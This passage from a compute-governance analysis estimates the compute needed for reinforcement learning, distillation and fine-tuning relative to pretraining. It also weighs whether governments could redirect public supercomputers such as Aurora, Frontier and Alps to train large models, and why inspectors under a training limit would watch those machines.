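
### Reinforcement learning, distillation and fine-tuning

Pretraining also accounts for less of the progress in language models than it did when BigScience trained BLOOM. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in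 that time came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to the reasoning models that these later stages produce.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem with a checkable solution, a program scores them, and the training software makes the successful answers more probable. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, or roughly 8N in total. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of answers, that is 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain Apertus. The share of GPU-hours would be higher because the chips run inefficiently while the model writes.

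Leading companies now go far beyond this, and some probably use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A public project can't match that, but it could do a useful amount of reinforcement learning.

Separate copies of the model can write answers on separate groups of nodes with little communication between them, so a centre could in principle fit some of the work into gaps between other jobs. But Coles and colleagues found the work difficult to run. The software was new, and few people had used it on thousands of GPUs. Building one version of the software environment took 8 to 10 hours, which made every correction slow. By default, each GPU also loaded its own copy of the 150-gigabyte model from disk, which required far more data than the shared storage could deliver. The engineers changed the program so that one process read the model and sent it to the others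 over the network. After this and other fixes, jobs could run for 18 to 24 hours without interruption.

Distillation takes even less compute. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, write answers and trains a weaker one, the student, to imitate them. If a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10 billion tokens and a student with 8 billion parameters trained on them once, the writing and training together would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Apertus. DeepSeek used this method when it trained V3 partly on the output of its reasoning model R1. The student usually remains weaker than its teacher at the skills it copies, so distillation spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones. The teacher's owner also has to allow this use.

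Almost any centre can fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a modest amount of new text. One pass through a billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about six hours on 64 of the chips in Alps.

A machine that could never pretrain a leading model could therefore still make a strong open model considerably more capable, for good or bad purposes, and limits on pretraining alone would not cover this. Anthropic's Kaplan raises a related problem with limits based on loss, which does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. In Lorica's summary, companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

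### Could a government redirect its machines?

Some evidence suggests that public supercomputers are too small to matter for advanced AI. They probably hold 1 to 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and at the growth rates Pilz and colleagues found, the gap between the leading company and public systems widens by about 40 per cent a year. A 90-day training run on all of Aurora would use less computation than the leading runs of late 2026, and a run on a realistic share of the machine would use far less.

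The opposite view is that the machines are a reserve that a government could use if it urgently needed a large model. The government would not have to wait for chips, buildings or power, because it already has them and ultimately decides who uses them. The Swiss centre already reassigns nodes through software, so deciding to displace other users would be harder than the technical work.

The United States has begun steering its science laboratories towards AI, mainly through the Genesis Mission. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the mission as a $5 billion effort. When the Department of Energy announced Solstice and Equinox, it said researchers would use them to train "new frontier models" for open science. Both show intent, but neither is a plan to devote existing machines to a single training run. Five billion dollars is also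 less than the AI industry's capital spending over two days at the 2026 rate.

A government could partly make up for a small machine by running it longer. In a year, Aurora at its record speed would perform 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2.3 × 10²⁶ after a 30 per cent loss, which is within the range of leading runs. But that speed was measured on the weather model, and a language model would run more slowly. Companies would also have advanced by the time the run finished. A year-long run makes sense for a government only if it can't buy computing time elsewhere or if the companies have stopped advancing.

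Combining machines is less promising. Frontier and Aurora could together deliver up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but they are in different states and have different chips. The weapons laboratories' experiment with training across sites used models and datasets far too small to show that a run this large would work. Two machines could more easily split the work of generating answers for reinforcement learning, or run separate experiments for the same project.

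Putting the reserve to use would also take time. The Swiss team needed about eight months from the start of serious preparation to release, even with engineers who knew the machine and help from its manufacturers. A government starting without a prepared dataset and tested software would probably need at least that long, and its first model would probably be weaker than expected for the amount of compute used.

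The argument that public machines are too small is much stronger if the goal is to compete with the leading companies in 2026. An American government with that goal would do better to rent the companies' chips, or take them over under emergency powers, because the companies have far more chips and staff who already train models at that scale.

Government supercomputers would matter more under an agreement that stopped large company training runs. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, a state laboratory that ignored it could exceed it in a few weeks on Aurora or Frontier, and DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model trained with a third of that compute can be capable. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to watch these machines, even though they are much smaller than today's company clusters.

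Public supercomputers could be very valuable to countries without large AI companies. Switzerland, for example, has no domestic equivalent of Google or Microsoft whose data centres it could take over. If foreign suppliers cut it off, its main computing resource for training its own model would be Alps, which could supply 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every three months.
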